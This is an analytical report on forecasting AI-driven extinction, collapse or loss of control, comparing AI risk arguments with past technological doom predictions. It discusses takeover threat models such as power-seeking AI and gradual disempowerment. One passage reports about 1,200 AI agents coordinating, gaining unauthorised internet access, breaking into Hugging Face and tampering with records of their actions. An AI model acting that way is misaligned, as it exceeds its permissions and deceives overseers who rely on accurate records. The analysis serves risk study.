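# How well social and economic arguments predict the end-of-civilisation scenarios proposed for advanced AI

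## What do the scenarios say, and what would it take to predict them?

An end-of-civilisation scenario is a course of events in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) leads to human extinction, lasting collapse, or permanent loss of human control over the future. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists have proposed many of them, and in May 2023 prominent AI researchers signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Experts disagree widely about how likely such outcomes are. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts it at effectively zero. Field also surveyed 111 AI specialists and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters, one that sees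 AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Only about a tenth of those who received the survey replied, so it is better evidence of how experts' views differ than of how many experts hold each view.

Part of the dispute is about computer science, but much of it is about people and markets. Economic arguments base their predictions on wages, growth, investment, prices or incentives to produce, while social arguments base theirs on rivalry, power, institutions or failures of cooperation. People used both kinds of argument to predict the future long before computers existed, so there is a record of past predictions to check.

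### Three outcomes

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines extinction as the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*. A disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. People live in many places, and some depend far less than others on modern infrastructure, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors.

In a lasting collapse, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. A collapse counts as recoverable if they can rebuild one, even without restoring today's institutions or technologies. In a permanent loss of control, humanity might remain numerous and even prosperous, but it loses its influence over where civilisation is going and any realistic means of regaining it. Handing decisions to machines is not a permanent loss of control as long as people can still take those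 decisions back.

All three definitions depend on permanence, which is the hardest part to support. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call harm "catastrophic" if it reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and "existential" if it does not allow recovery. The Black Death killed a third of Europe's people, and Europe recovered. Grey and Segerie consider a collapse with no recovery possible but extremely improbable. If they are right, most of the risk in the AI scenarios comes from extinction and loss of control.

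### Four arguments about people and markets

The first argument concerns bargaining power. States and firms look after people partly because people pay taxes, generate profits, vote and sometimes revolt. In the online essay *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that once machines do the work more cheaply, governments and companies will lose their incentive to pay for schools, wages and welfare, as the rulers of some oil states already have. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to culture and government, and its scenario doesn't require any AI to seek power.

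Another argument concerns the automation of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems take over more of the work of building AI systems, so that each generation adds to the research workforce that produces the next. Years of progress might then fit into months, leaving little time for institutions to adapt or for people to oversee the work. The paper also lists what could slow the loop: good ideas become harder to find, computing power and data are limited, some tasks are hard to automate, and training a large model can take three months or more.

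The argument from racing applies to firms and to states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that if the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as good as the most competent humans at most mental work) might dominate the world, each rival has a reason to cut safety to get there first. Economists' models of such races complicate the argument. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits Stuart Armstrong and colleagues with showing in 2016 that the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives. It also describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share a risk of disaster and can race perpetually if that risk is low, but not if it is high. How much recklessness to expect therefore depends on how dangerous the technology is.

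Finally, power may concentrate. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that when growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose one country runs a year behind another. If both grow at a steady 3% a year, the leader's economy stays 3% larger. Now suppose instead that the leader's output is inversely proportional to the time left before some date, and the other country follows the same curve a year later. The leader's economy is 10% larger with ten years to go, twice as large with one year to go, and thirteen times as large with a month to go. No real economy could follow such a curve to its end, but following it briefly might be enough for a leader to make a temporary advantage permanent.

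### Where the technical arguments come in

A technical argument is about the AI system itself. Training may give a system goals that its designers did not intend, and since power is useful for almost any goal, a capable system with the wrong goals might try to take power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the best-known careful version of this argument. It has six premises about the period up to 2070, and Carlsmith gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

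| Premise | Probability | Mainly a claim about |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | Technology |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Economics |
| Systems that would seek power against their makers' wishes are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Technology and incentives |
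| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Technology and rivalry |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | Capability and society's response |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Values |

Multiplied together, the six numbers come to about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

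The right-hand column, which is not Carlsmith's, shows how much the technical and social claims depend on each other. A system with bad goals does little harm if nobody deploys it, and competition is the usual explanation for why somebody would. A race to sell obedient machines could end in a war or a dictatorship, but not in machines seizing power for themselves. Most scenarios depend on both kinds of claim. The exceptions are deliberate misuse, where the AI does exactly what a malicious person asks, and the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

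### From a capable system to the end of civilisation

Sienicki and Sienicki break the path to disaster into five steps, each of which needs its own evidence. An AI-related hazard has real effects in the world, the effects spread widely, attempts to stop them fail, the damage reaches the scale of civilisation, and then survival or recovery fails as well. Loss of control can follow a quieter path, which also needs evidence for each step: authority passes to machines, human influence erodes, and the means of restoring it disappear.

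Carlsmith's figures show how much the total probability rises when the early premises come true. If somebody builds the systems in question, making the first premise certain, the total rises from 5% to about 8%. If the incentives become certain too, it rises to about 10%. If AI systems had already seized power on a scale that caused a trillion dollars of damage, settling the first four premises, the total would be 38%, and humanity would still be more likely than not to contain the problem. This arithmetic holds the later probabilities fixed, which may be wrong. Carlsmith warns that people find it hard to imagine how they would revise their views once the earlier premises had come true.

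Chan and colleagues describe a real incident in which about 1,200 AI agents inside OpenAI, working on security tests that were meant to be separate, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents gained unauthorised internet access, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This is strong evidence that current systems can leave the environment their makers put them in and act together when they do, but it isn't evidence that people would be unable to stop a larger outbreak, let alone that they couldn't recover from one.

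Recovery has its own place in the sum. Write *C* for a civilisation-scale catastrophe and *Q* for the chance that, if one happens, humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes. Then Sienicki and Sienicki's accounting is:

P(permanent outcome) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(permanent outcome without *C*)

If someone gave catastrophe a 10% chance and put *Q* at 90%, the first term would be 1%. Evidence that doubled the chance of catastrophe would raise that term to 2%, but *Q* might still be a guess. The last term covers the possibility of losing control without a catastrophe, so research on disasters cannot determine its size.

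### How to judge a forecast

A forecasting question resolves when its answer becomes known under criteria fixed in advance. Many claims about AI cannot be resolved this way. Carlsmith writes that his premises are not precise enough for prediction markets, although the trillion-dollar threshold comes close. Researchers also use the same term for different outcomes. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of progress in months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for capabilities that become infinite in finite time. A forecaster could be right about one and wrong about the other. Claims of permanence are even harder to resolve, because a society that has not recovered after fifty years may still recover after a hundred.

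Each of Carlsmith's numbers after the first is a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of one event assuming that another has happened. Conditional forecasts let people see which steps they disagree about. Two analysts may disagree about every step and still both give an overall probability of 5%, or they may differ tenfold overall because they disagree about a single step.

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases. The cases they count as comparable are the reference class, and the choice of reference class can determine the answer. Drago and Laine compare AGI to coal and oil rather than to the plough or the steam engine, and much of their pessimism follows from that choice. Outcomes vary even among oil states. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar resource income per head, each under one long-serving autocrat.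 Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has built a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion. Carlsmith places his own work in the reference class of detailed visions of the future "of this type", which he suspects are generally wrong.

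Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them occur. Calibration can only be established over many forecasts, and it is only part of forecasting skill. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

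Scoring rules measure accuracy more fully. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With natural logarithms, the same forecast scores about 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it does not. Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 90% and says so has an expected Brier score of 0.09, whereas rounding up to 100% would raise it to 0.10.

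The two rules score forecasts of rare events very differently. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. If nothing happens, both have nearly perfect scores. If the disaster happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 1.00), but the second forecaster's logarithmic score is twice as bad (9.2 against 4.6). Years without a disaster are therefore very little evidence of which forecaster was right, and after an extinction nobody would be left to calculate the scores.

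### Three tests

Predictions have to be judged on indirect evidence instead. Part of this evidence is the record of past predictions, which includes how earlier warnings of technological catastrophe turned out and how well the same economic and social arguments did when people applied them to other technologies. The rest is the skill of the forecasters, meaning whether they have been accurate on questions that did resolve and whether that accuracy carries over to distant or unprecedented events. These tests apply equally to a forecast of nearly zero and a forecast of 99%.

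The third test uses intermediate predictions, which anyone can check now and which should come true before the catastrophe if the scenario is right. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 with dates attached, contains many. If Drago and Laine's scenario is right, government revenue in rich countries should come to resemble that of oil states. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. For the argument about explosive growth, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would speed up without more human researchers or computing power if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and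 they find that the figure has been rising.

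## How have past predictions of technological catastrophe turned out?

People have warned for more than a century that new technology would destroy civilisation. Most of these warnings were too vague to check, but six well-known ones named a mechanism and an outcome. They concerned a great war, bombing, nuclear weapons, famine, industrial growth and burning oil wells. All except the oil-well warning relied heavily on claims about how people and economies would behave.

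### A war that nobody could win

Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker and railway magnate, spent eight years studying how the great powers would fight their next war and published the results in six volumes in 1898. His argument in *Is War Now Impossible?*, the 1899 English abridgement, began with the rifle. A soldier could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, his bullets flew almost flat for a mile, and smokeless powder kept him hidden. By Bloch's figures, 100 men in a trench could stop 336 out of 400 attackers before they had crossed 300 yards. He predicted that both armies would therefore dig in, neither would be able to reach the other, and the war would drag on until one side ran out of food or money.

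The economic half of the argument mattered more to Bloch. He expected the two alliances to call up about ten million men, who would cost £4 million a day to feed and maintain. A single year of war would cost more than all of Europe's wars between 1815 and 1878. Mobilisation would also take workers off the farms just as trade with the enemy stopped, and Germany's own wheat already fell 102 days short of feeding the country for a year. Hunger would reach the industrial cities first, where socialism was strongest, and the war would end in bankruptcy and revolution. Bloch called all this a "simple demonstrable fact". According to his entry in the encyclopaedia 1914-1918-online, *Bloch, Jan Gotlib* (2014), he also foresaw the end of European civilisation.

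Much of the forecast came true after 1914. The armies dug trenches, and the war lasted more than four years. Harrison (2014), in *Myths of the Great War*, calculates that over 6,000 soldiers died on an average day and cites an estimate of about 750,000 excess deaths among German civilians, most of them probably from hunger. Revolutions brought down the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies.

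Bloch was less accurate about who would suffer most. He thought Russia could bear a long war better than its neighbours because it exported grain, but Russia collapsed first. He described Britain as a besieged fortress with three months' bread. Britain did import about 60% of its calories, against 20–25% for Germany, but Germany starved. Harrison explains that Germany had gone to war with its main trading partners and had stripped its farms of men, horses and chemicals. Price controls then gave farmers a reason to keep food for themselves. Bloch had seen the danger to farm labour, but he could not foresee how well each government would manage it.

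Bloch was also wrong that no side could win. In the thirty months after the Battle of the Somme began, British factories made more than five times as many shells and 33 times as many tanks as in a similar period before it. Better weapons and American troops eventually broke the stalemate. The war was as terrible as Bloch expected, but European societies sustained it for years without collapsing in the way he had described.

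History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War* says Bloch was right about the fighting but wrong that governments would avoid it. Bloch's own claim was more guarded. He admitted that nations might try such a war, but said they could do so only "at the price of suicide". He hoped that leaders who understood the danger would hold back. Harrison's evidence shows why that hope failed. The few men who chose war in Berlin and Vienna had a fair idea of what was coming, and some expected to lose. They chose it anyway because they believed that Russia was growing stronger every year and that waiting would leave them even worse off. Participants in any race could make the same choice if they fear falling behind more than they fear the shared danger.

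In *Europe's Optical Illusion* (1909) and its expanded version, Norman Angell made a purely economic case against war. He argued that modern wealth rests on credit and contracts, so a conqueror who seizes property destroys the credit that gives it value, and one who leaves property alone gains nothing. When Germany annexed Alsace in 1871, for example, no German received any Alsatian's property. Investors also trusted small, weak countries at least as much as strong ones, with Belgian 3% bonds trading at 96 and German ones at 82.

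In a preface added to *The Great Illusion* (1910) in October 1913, Angell explained that his argument was "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". People often remember him as having said, just before war broke out, that it had become impossible. World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* also corrects this mistake. The outbreak of war does not refute Angell's argument, but it does count against his hope that better economic understanding would weaken the motive for aggression. Businesspeople in every country already opposed the war, as Harrison shows, but they did not make the decision to fight.

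### Bombing and the end of civilisation

Between the world wars, many people expected aircraft to complete the destruction begun in the First World War. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told the House of Commons that air power, more than any other force, would destroy European civilisation in the next war. He treated the outcome as certain, describing civilisation as "wiped out, as it will be". Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a sceptical essay on popular fears of technology, quotes the speech at length. In the same debate Clement Attlee, also a future prime minister, predicted that civilisation would perish unless governments restrained air warfare.

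British officials turned this fear into casualty estimates. In *The Expected Consequences* (1950), Richard Titmuss, the official historian of Britain's wartime social services, traced the estimates to 1924, when the Air Staff looked at the few German raids on London in 1917–18 and concluded that each ton of bombs would kill or injure fifty people. For years afterwards, officials multiplied each new estimate of German bombing capacity by fifty. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the number had come from. One department then raised it to 72 because of reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona.

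In 1937 a government committee assumed that sixty days of bombing would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need up to 2.8 million hospital beds, and in April 1939 it sent local authorities a million burial forms. Psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, which would have meant three or four million cases of panic and hysteria within six months.

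Bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole war, a tenth of what the committee had expected in two months. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of the same history, Titmuss estimates that a ton of bombs on a large city killed or injured fifteen to twenty people. The planners had also overestimated how fast the bombs would fall, but their bigger mistake was overestimating the casualties per ton. Germany dropped about 71,000 tons on Britain over more than five years. At fifty casualties a ton, that would have meant over 3.5 million dead and injured, but the true figure was about 295,000.

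Shelters and evacuation explain part of the gap between predicted and actual casualties, and even moving a few miles from the centre of London made people much safer. But Titmuss thinks the gap is too wide for any technical explanation, and blames uncritical use of old evidence, a lack of research on explosives and an exaggerated view of German strength. The predicted mass panic did not happen either.

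The planners also underestimated how many homes each ton of bombs would damage. For every civilian killed, 35 lost the use of their homes. The authorities had prepared for mass burials and were surprised by the number of homeless people.

Britain's experience alone doesn't show how destructive bombing can be. *The Blitz*, a short history of the period, puts deaths at around 500,000 in German cities and 90,000 to 140,000 from the atomic bomb at Hiroshima. The British estimate of 600,000 deaths was therefore not absurd for a long campaign by a stronger air force. But German society kept functioning until armies occupied the country, and Palladium notes that Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations in about a decade. Bombers devastated cities, as Baldwin predicted, but he was wrong to expect the end of civilisation.

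### A nuclear explosion within ten years

In December 1960 the novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow warned the American Association for the Advancement of Science about what would happen without an agreement to restrict nuclear weapons. He said it was certain that China and several other states would have them within six years, and that some of the bombs would go off within ten years at most.

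In his published speech *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, Snow argued that plutonium was relatively easy to make, so a dozen or more states could have bombs in perhaps six years. He also argued that if enough states made enough bombs, it was statistically certain that accident, folly or madness would set some of them off. *Accidental War*, an early-1960s article by Goldstein and Miller, reports a related forecast by Snow that twelve countries would be able to make the material for bombs by 1965.

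China tested a bomb in October 1964, well within Snow's time limit. Israel probably had a weapon by the late 1960s, but no other country had newly acquired one. Snow had estimated which countries could build a bomb, but most of those that could chose not to. No nuclear weapon exploded by accident or in an attack in the ten years after his speech, and none had by December 2026.

In Snow's defence, his forecast was conditional, and governments did sign a partial test ban in 1963 and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. However, the combined American and Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 20,000 warheads in 1960 to more than 37,000 in 1970, so the danger from sheer numbers remained. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs also crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. The conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but engineers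 had designed the weapons so that such an accident was very unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion.

The statistical argument gives no date for an explosion. If the chance of an explosion in any year is *p*, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as the years pass if *p* stays above zero. To be 95% sure of an explosion within ten years, Snow would have needed a yearly chance of about 26%. If the yearly chance were 1%, the chance over ten years would be under 10%, and the chance of no explosion in the 66 years since his speech would be about 50%. The record therefore rules out a danger as great as Snow's deadline required, but not a much smaller one that would still be alarming.

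### Famine, and a bet about metals

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. He reasoned that the world's population was on course to double in about 35 years, that farmers could not keep up, and that death rates would rise if birth rates did not fall. Ehrlich presented the book's more detailed scenarios only as possibilities, but he did not qualify his opening prediction in this way.

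Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, but the world death rate fell. Plant breeders had already developed short, high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice. With the new wheat and more fertiliser and irrigation, India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Birth rates also fell, from an average of about five children per woman when Ehrlich wrote to fewer than two and a half now. The population has still more than doubled, to over 8 billion, but food production has grown faster. In 2009, Ehrlich and his wife Anne nevertheless argued that the book had been too optimistic, because it had underestimated slower kinds of environmental damage.

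The economist Julian Simon argued against Ehrlich that when a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it, use less of it or replace it. In 1980 he offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay him. All five inflation-adjusted prices fell, although the world's population grew by more than 800 million, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

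Simon's reasoning explains part of the fall. Manufacturers had replaced tin with aluminium in many cans, for example. But he was also lucky with the dates. Metal prices were high in 1980, and in 1985 an international agreement that had been propping up the price of tin collapsed. In *Luck or Skill?* (2010), the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in more than 60% of other ten-year periods since 1900.

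That result doesn't show that Ehrlich's general view was right either. The periods overlap, so a century of prices contains only about ten separate decades, and wars and booms pushed prices up in several of those. Metal prices are also a poor measure of whether people are starving. The famine forecast failed because of what happened to harvests and birth rates, so it would have been just as wrong if Ehrlich had won his bet.

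### The limits to growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues, was more careful. The team, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a computer model called World3 that linked population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the model, for instance, more industry raised food production but also used up resources and added pollution, which later reduced harvests and shortened lives. The team ran the model from 1900 to 2100 under different assumptions.

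In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in how the world worked, industry and food per person peaked in the early decades of the 21st century. Resources became so expensive to extract that industry had too little left to invest, and output collapsed. Population began to fall some decades later. When the modellers doubled the initial stock of resources, pollution caused the collapse. In other runs, early limits on population and industrial growth produced a stable world. The team concluded that if trends did not change, growth would end within a hundred years, most probably in a sudden decline. They warned that the exact timing in the runs was not meaningful.

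Critics have often reported that *The Limits to Growth* predicted the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. These dates come from a table showing how exponential growth in use shortens the time that reserves last. If known reserves would last *s* years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate *r* each year, they last only ln(1 + *rs*)/*r* years. Known reserves of chromium would have lasted 420 years at the 1972 rate, but only 95 years with use growing at 2.6% a year. Even five times the known reserves would have lasted only 154 years. For oil the corresponding figures were 31, 20 and 50 years, and critics took the 1992 date from the 20-year figure without mentioning the 50-year one.

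They have a point, though, because the 50 years have also passed and oil has not run out. Reserves are only what companies have found and can extract at a profit, so they grow with exploration and better technology. Palladium counts the whole book as a failed prophecy, since metals and fuels are more abundant than in 1972. This is evidence against the modellers' assumptions about resources, but the collapse in their standard run was not due until this century.

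Later comparisons with data have been more favourable to the model. In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner found that thirty years of data fitted the standard run well. In 2021 Gaya Herrington, a sustainability researcher, compared data with four runs of a later version of the model. The two that fitted best assumed doubled resources, which led to collapse, and rapid technological progress, which led to falling output but no population collapse. These results provide little evidence about whether a collapse will happen, because the runs look similar while growth continues and separate only afterwards. In 1973 a group at the University of Sussex had found that the outcome depended on assumptions about technology. When they let resource supplies and pollution control improve by a per cent or two each year, the collapse receded or disappeared. The data do not yet show whose assumptions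 were better, so the forecast remains unresolved.

### Smoke over Kuwait

Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from cities set on fire in a nuclear war would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air, and block sunlight for years. Harvests would fail and billions might starve. No experiment can test the whole theory, but when Iraq threatened to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in January 1991, some of the scientists behind it forecast the effects of the smoke. One of them, the astronomer Carl Sagan, warned that if the wells burned for months, enough smoke might reach the upper atmosphere to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. He compared the possible effects to those of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which caused a "year without a summer". The physicist Fred Singer replied that the smoke would stay low and that rain would remove it within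 days.

Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells alight, and crews put out the last fire in November. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke of the University of Washington flew through the smoke that spring. They found that it blocked 75–80% of sunlight in parts of the Gulf region but probably had no significant effect on the global climate. The fires produced less smoke than expected, and the smoke was less black, did not rise high and did not stay in the air for long. Singer had underestimated the height of the smoke but was much closer on its effects. Sagan later acknowledged in a book that his forecast had been wrong.

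The 1991 Kuwait oil fires tested one link in the argument for nuclear winter, the rise of smoke into the stratosphere, under conditions fairly unfavourable to that rise. Hobbs and Radke measured about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. Even if the fires had produced soot at that rate until November, the total would have been under a million tonnes, scattered across several oil fields. Studies of a nuclear war between India and Pakistan often assume about 5 million tonnes, and those of a war between the United States and Russia up to 150 million, much of it from firestorms in dense cities.

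Palladium also cites Canadian wildfires in 2017, whose smoke reached the stratosphere but cleared faster than the models of nuclear winter had implied. However, the smoke's rise supports part of the theory. Pengfei Yu and colleagues reported in 2019 that sunlight heated the black carbon in the smoke and lifted it from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, which is how soot is supposed to rise in a nuclear winter. It is still uncertain how much smoke a burning city would send into the stratosphere.

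### Where the predictions went wrong

These six cases are famous examples chosen for what they can teach, not a random sample of all past warnings, so a success rate calculated from them would be meaningless. Any such list also leaves out catastrophes that nobody survived to record.

| Prediction | Stated confidence | What happened | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloch, 1898: a great war would mean stalemate, famine and revolution | "Demonstrable fact", no date | Largely came true in 1914–18 | Thought no side could win and hoped leaders would hold back |
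| Baldwin, 1932: bombing would end European civilisation | Certain, in the next war | Cities devastated, civilisation survived | Overestimated casualties and panic |
| Snow, 1960: nuclear bombs would go off | Certain within ten years, without an agreement | No nuclear explosion by accident or in an attack since then | Turned a possible long-run danger into a short deadline |
| Ehrlich, 1968: hundreds of millions would starve | Certain, in the 1970s | A few million died in famines | Underestimated farming and falling birth rates |
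| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972: growth would end in decline | Most probable outcome within 100 years if trends continued | Not yet resolved | Resource estimates too low |
| Sagan, 1991: oil smoke could disrupt Asian farming | Possible, if the wells burned for months | Severe local effects only | Overestimated how high the smoke would rise |

In most of the cases the hazard was real. The great war came, bombers attacked cities, the population doubled and the wells burned. The forecasts usually failed at a later step, when they predicted that local or temporary harm would become general or permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a five-step path from a hazard to the end of civilisation, and in these cases the early steps were easier to predict.

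One reason these forecasts have failed is that people have adapted. They dug shelters, left the cities, bred better wheat, had fewer children and made bombs safer. Forecasters tend to see the danger in detail but assume that people will not change how they respond. People do not always adapt well, however. Britain and Germany both faced food shortages after 1914, and Germany's response made its shortage worse. A warning can also lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts, which makes some failed forecasts hard to distinguish from averted disasters.

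Substitution is the kind of adaptation that matters most for economic arguments. When a resource with a price becomes scarce, the price rises and people can profit by finding more of it or using something else, which is why forecasts based on known reserves have done badly. This protection is weaker where the harm falls on people who have no say in the decision. The leaders of 1914, for example, had no reward for keeping the peace comparable to the profit that high prices could bring someone who found more copper in 1980.

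The remaining problems were with timing. Snow and Ehrlich each described a process that might end badly, but their evidence couldn't support the deadlines they gave. Bloch gave no date, and the war he described began sixteen years after he published, by which time many people had stopped expecting it. Simon won a ten-year bet that he would have lost in most other decades. A prediction made with certainty that turns out wrong gets the worst possible Brier score and an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule, so Baldwin, Snow and Ehrlich would all have scored better by admitting some doubt.

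## What can we learn from catastrophes that did not happen?

No warning that civilisation would end has come true so far, and some people dismiss the warnings about AI for this reason. How much this record should count depends on whether the earlier dangers were false alarms or disasters that somebody prevented. It also depends on whether anyone could have survived to record a correct warning, and on how closely the earlier cases resemble AI.

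### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, which meant that many computers would mistake the year 2000 for 1900. By the late 1990s people feared that this "Y2K bug" would stop banks, power grids and transport on 1 January 2000, and a few expected industrial society to collapse. Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs. Estimates of worldwide spending range from about $300 billion (The Conversation) to $500 billion. When the day came, almost nothing serious went wrong.

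Y2K did little damage either because the repairs worked or because the danger had been small. The best way to tell is to look at places that made few repairs. In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2004) points out that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that Italians worked only on critical systems. Eastern European countries did almost nothing, and many of the 23 million small businesses in the United States were not ready. These countries and the unprepared businesses came through about as well as the organisations that had checked everything. Two months before 1 January 2000, a British business group had advised travellers to stay out of Italy and Germany for five weeks.

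Quiggin also thinks the answer was visible in advance. Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to spread concern, estimated that 35% of failures would happen during 1999, because many accounting systems would start handling dates in 2000 before the year began. But 1999 passed without any reported failure of a critical system, so this intermediate prediction had failed while there was still time to save money.

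*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, defended the spending on Y2K. The committee was still worried about Italy, China and Russia in September 1999, when it warned that breakdowns abroad could cause shortages and a mild downturn in the US (Los Angeles Times, *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*). Afterwards it explained why these countries had escaped the breakdowns it had feared. It said they had made more repairs in the last two months than anyone realised, using tools and lessons from the countries that started early. By its account, multinational companies had also fixed their own foreign sites, some operators had switched to manual control, and others had turned their computers' clocks back.

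Quiggin answers most of these objections. If the danger lay in millions of devices that each needed checking, latecomers could not have caught up in two months by borrowing ideas. If they could, Australia should have waited and borrowed too. He also rejects the argument that less advanced countries had less to lose, since Italy was full of computers and older systems were supposed to be the most vulnerable.

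The Senate committee was judging a Y2K effort it had promoted, and Quiggin had been a public sceptic since 1998, so both had a stake in the verdict. The most telling evidence comes from the committee itself. In early 1999 experts had expected 2–3% of the chips embedded in equipment to fail, but tests later that year put the figure at 0.001%. The figure fell because the chips had never been as dangerous as people thought, not because anyone had repaired them.

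Some of the repairs were still worth making. Even Quiggin accepts that they prevented minor problems and that a few critical systems needed the work. Communications of the ACM's *A Tale of Two Thousands* goes further, arguing that serious social disruption could have occurred without the progress made in the final six months. Italy's experience does not rule that out, because Italy did repair its critical systems. But its late and partial effort was enough, which is hard to reconcile with a threat to civilisation.

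The depletion of the ozone layer is a much better example of a disaster that people prevented. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic stations had fallen by about a third. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the 1987 Montreal Protocol and later banned almost all production.

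We can't observe a world without the Montreal Protocol, so scientists have modelled one. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 this world had lost two-thirds of its ozone layer, and the midday summer sun in a city such as Washington could burn skin in about five minutes. In 2021 Paul Young and colleagues also included the warming effect of the CFCs themselves and the damage to plants, which would then absorb less carbon dioxide. Their simulated world was about 2.5°C hotter by 2100 than it would have been with the treaty.

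These models share a weakness with the failed forecasts of famine and bombing, because they assume that nobody responds for decades. People would probably have restricted CFCs once skin cancers multiplied, but the main CFCs stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years, so the ozone layer would have recovered slowly. The evidence that chlorine destroys ozone does not depend on the models. Scientists using aircraft to sample the ozone hole in 1987 found that ozone fell sharply where reactive chlorine rose, and the ozone layer has begun to recover as chlorine has declined.

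Palladium lists the replacement of CFCs among the problems that industry proved able to solve. Industry supplied the substitutes, but DuPont, the largest producer, had largely stopped looking for them in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. A shortage of copper raises its price, but damage to the ozone layer did not raise the price of CFCs, so it took a treaty to make the substitutes worth selling.

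Y2K, unlike ozone depletion, therefore counts against later warnings of technological collapse. Anyone counting failed predictions has to judge case by case whether precautions prevented the disaster. That explanation is less credible when places that took few precautions did just as well.

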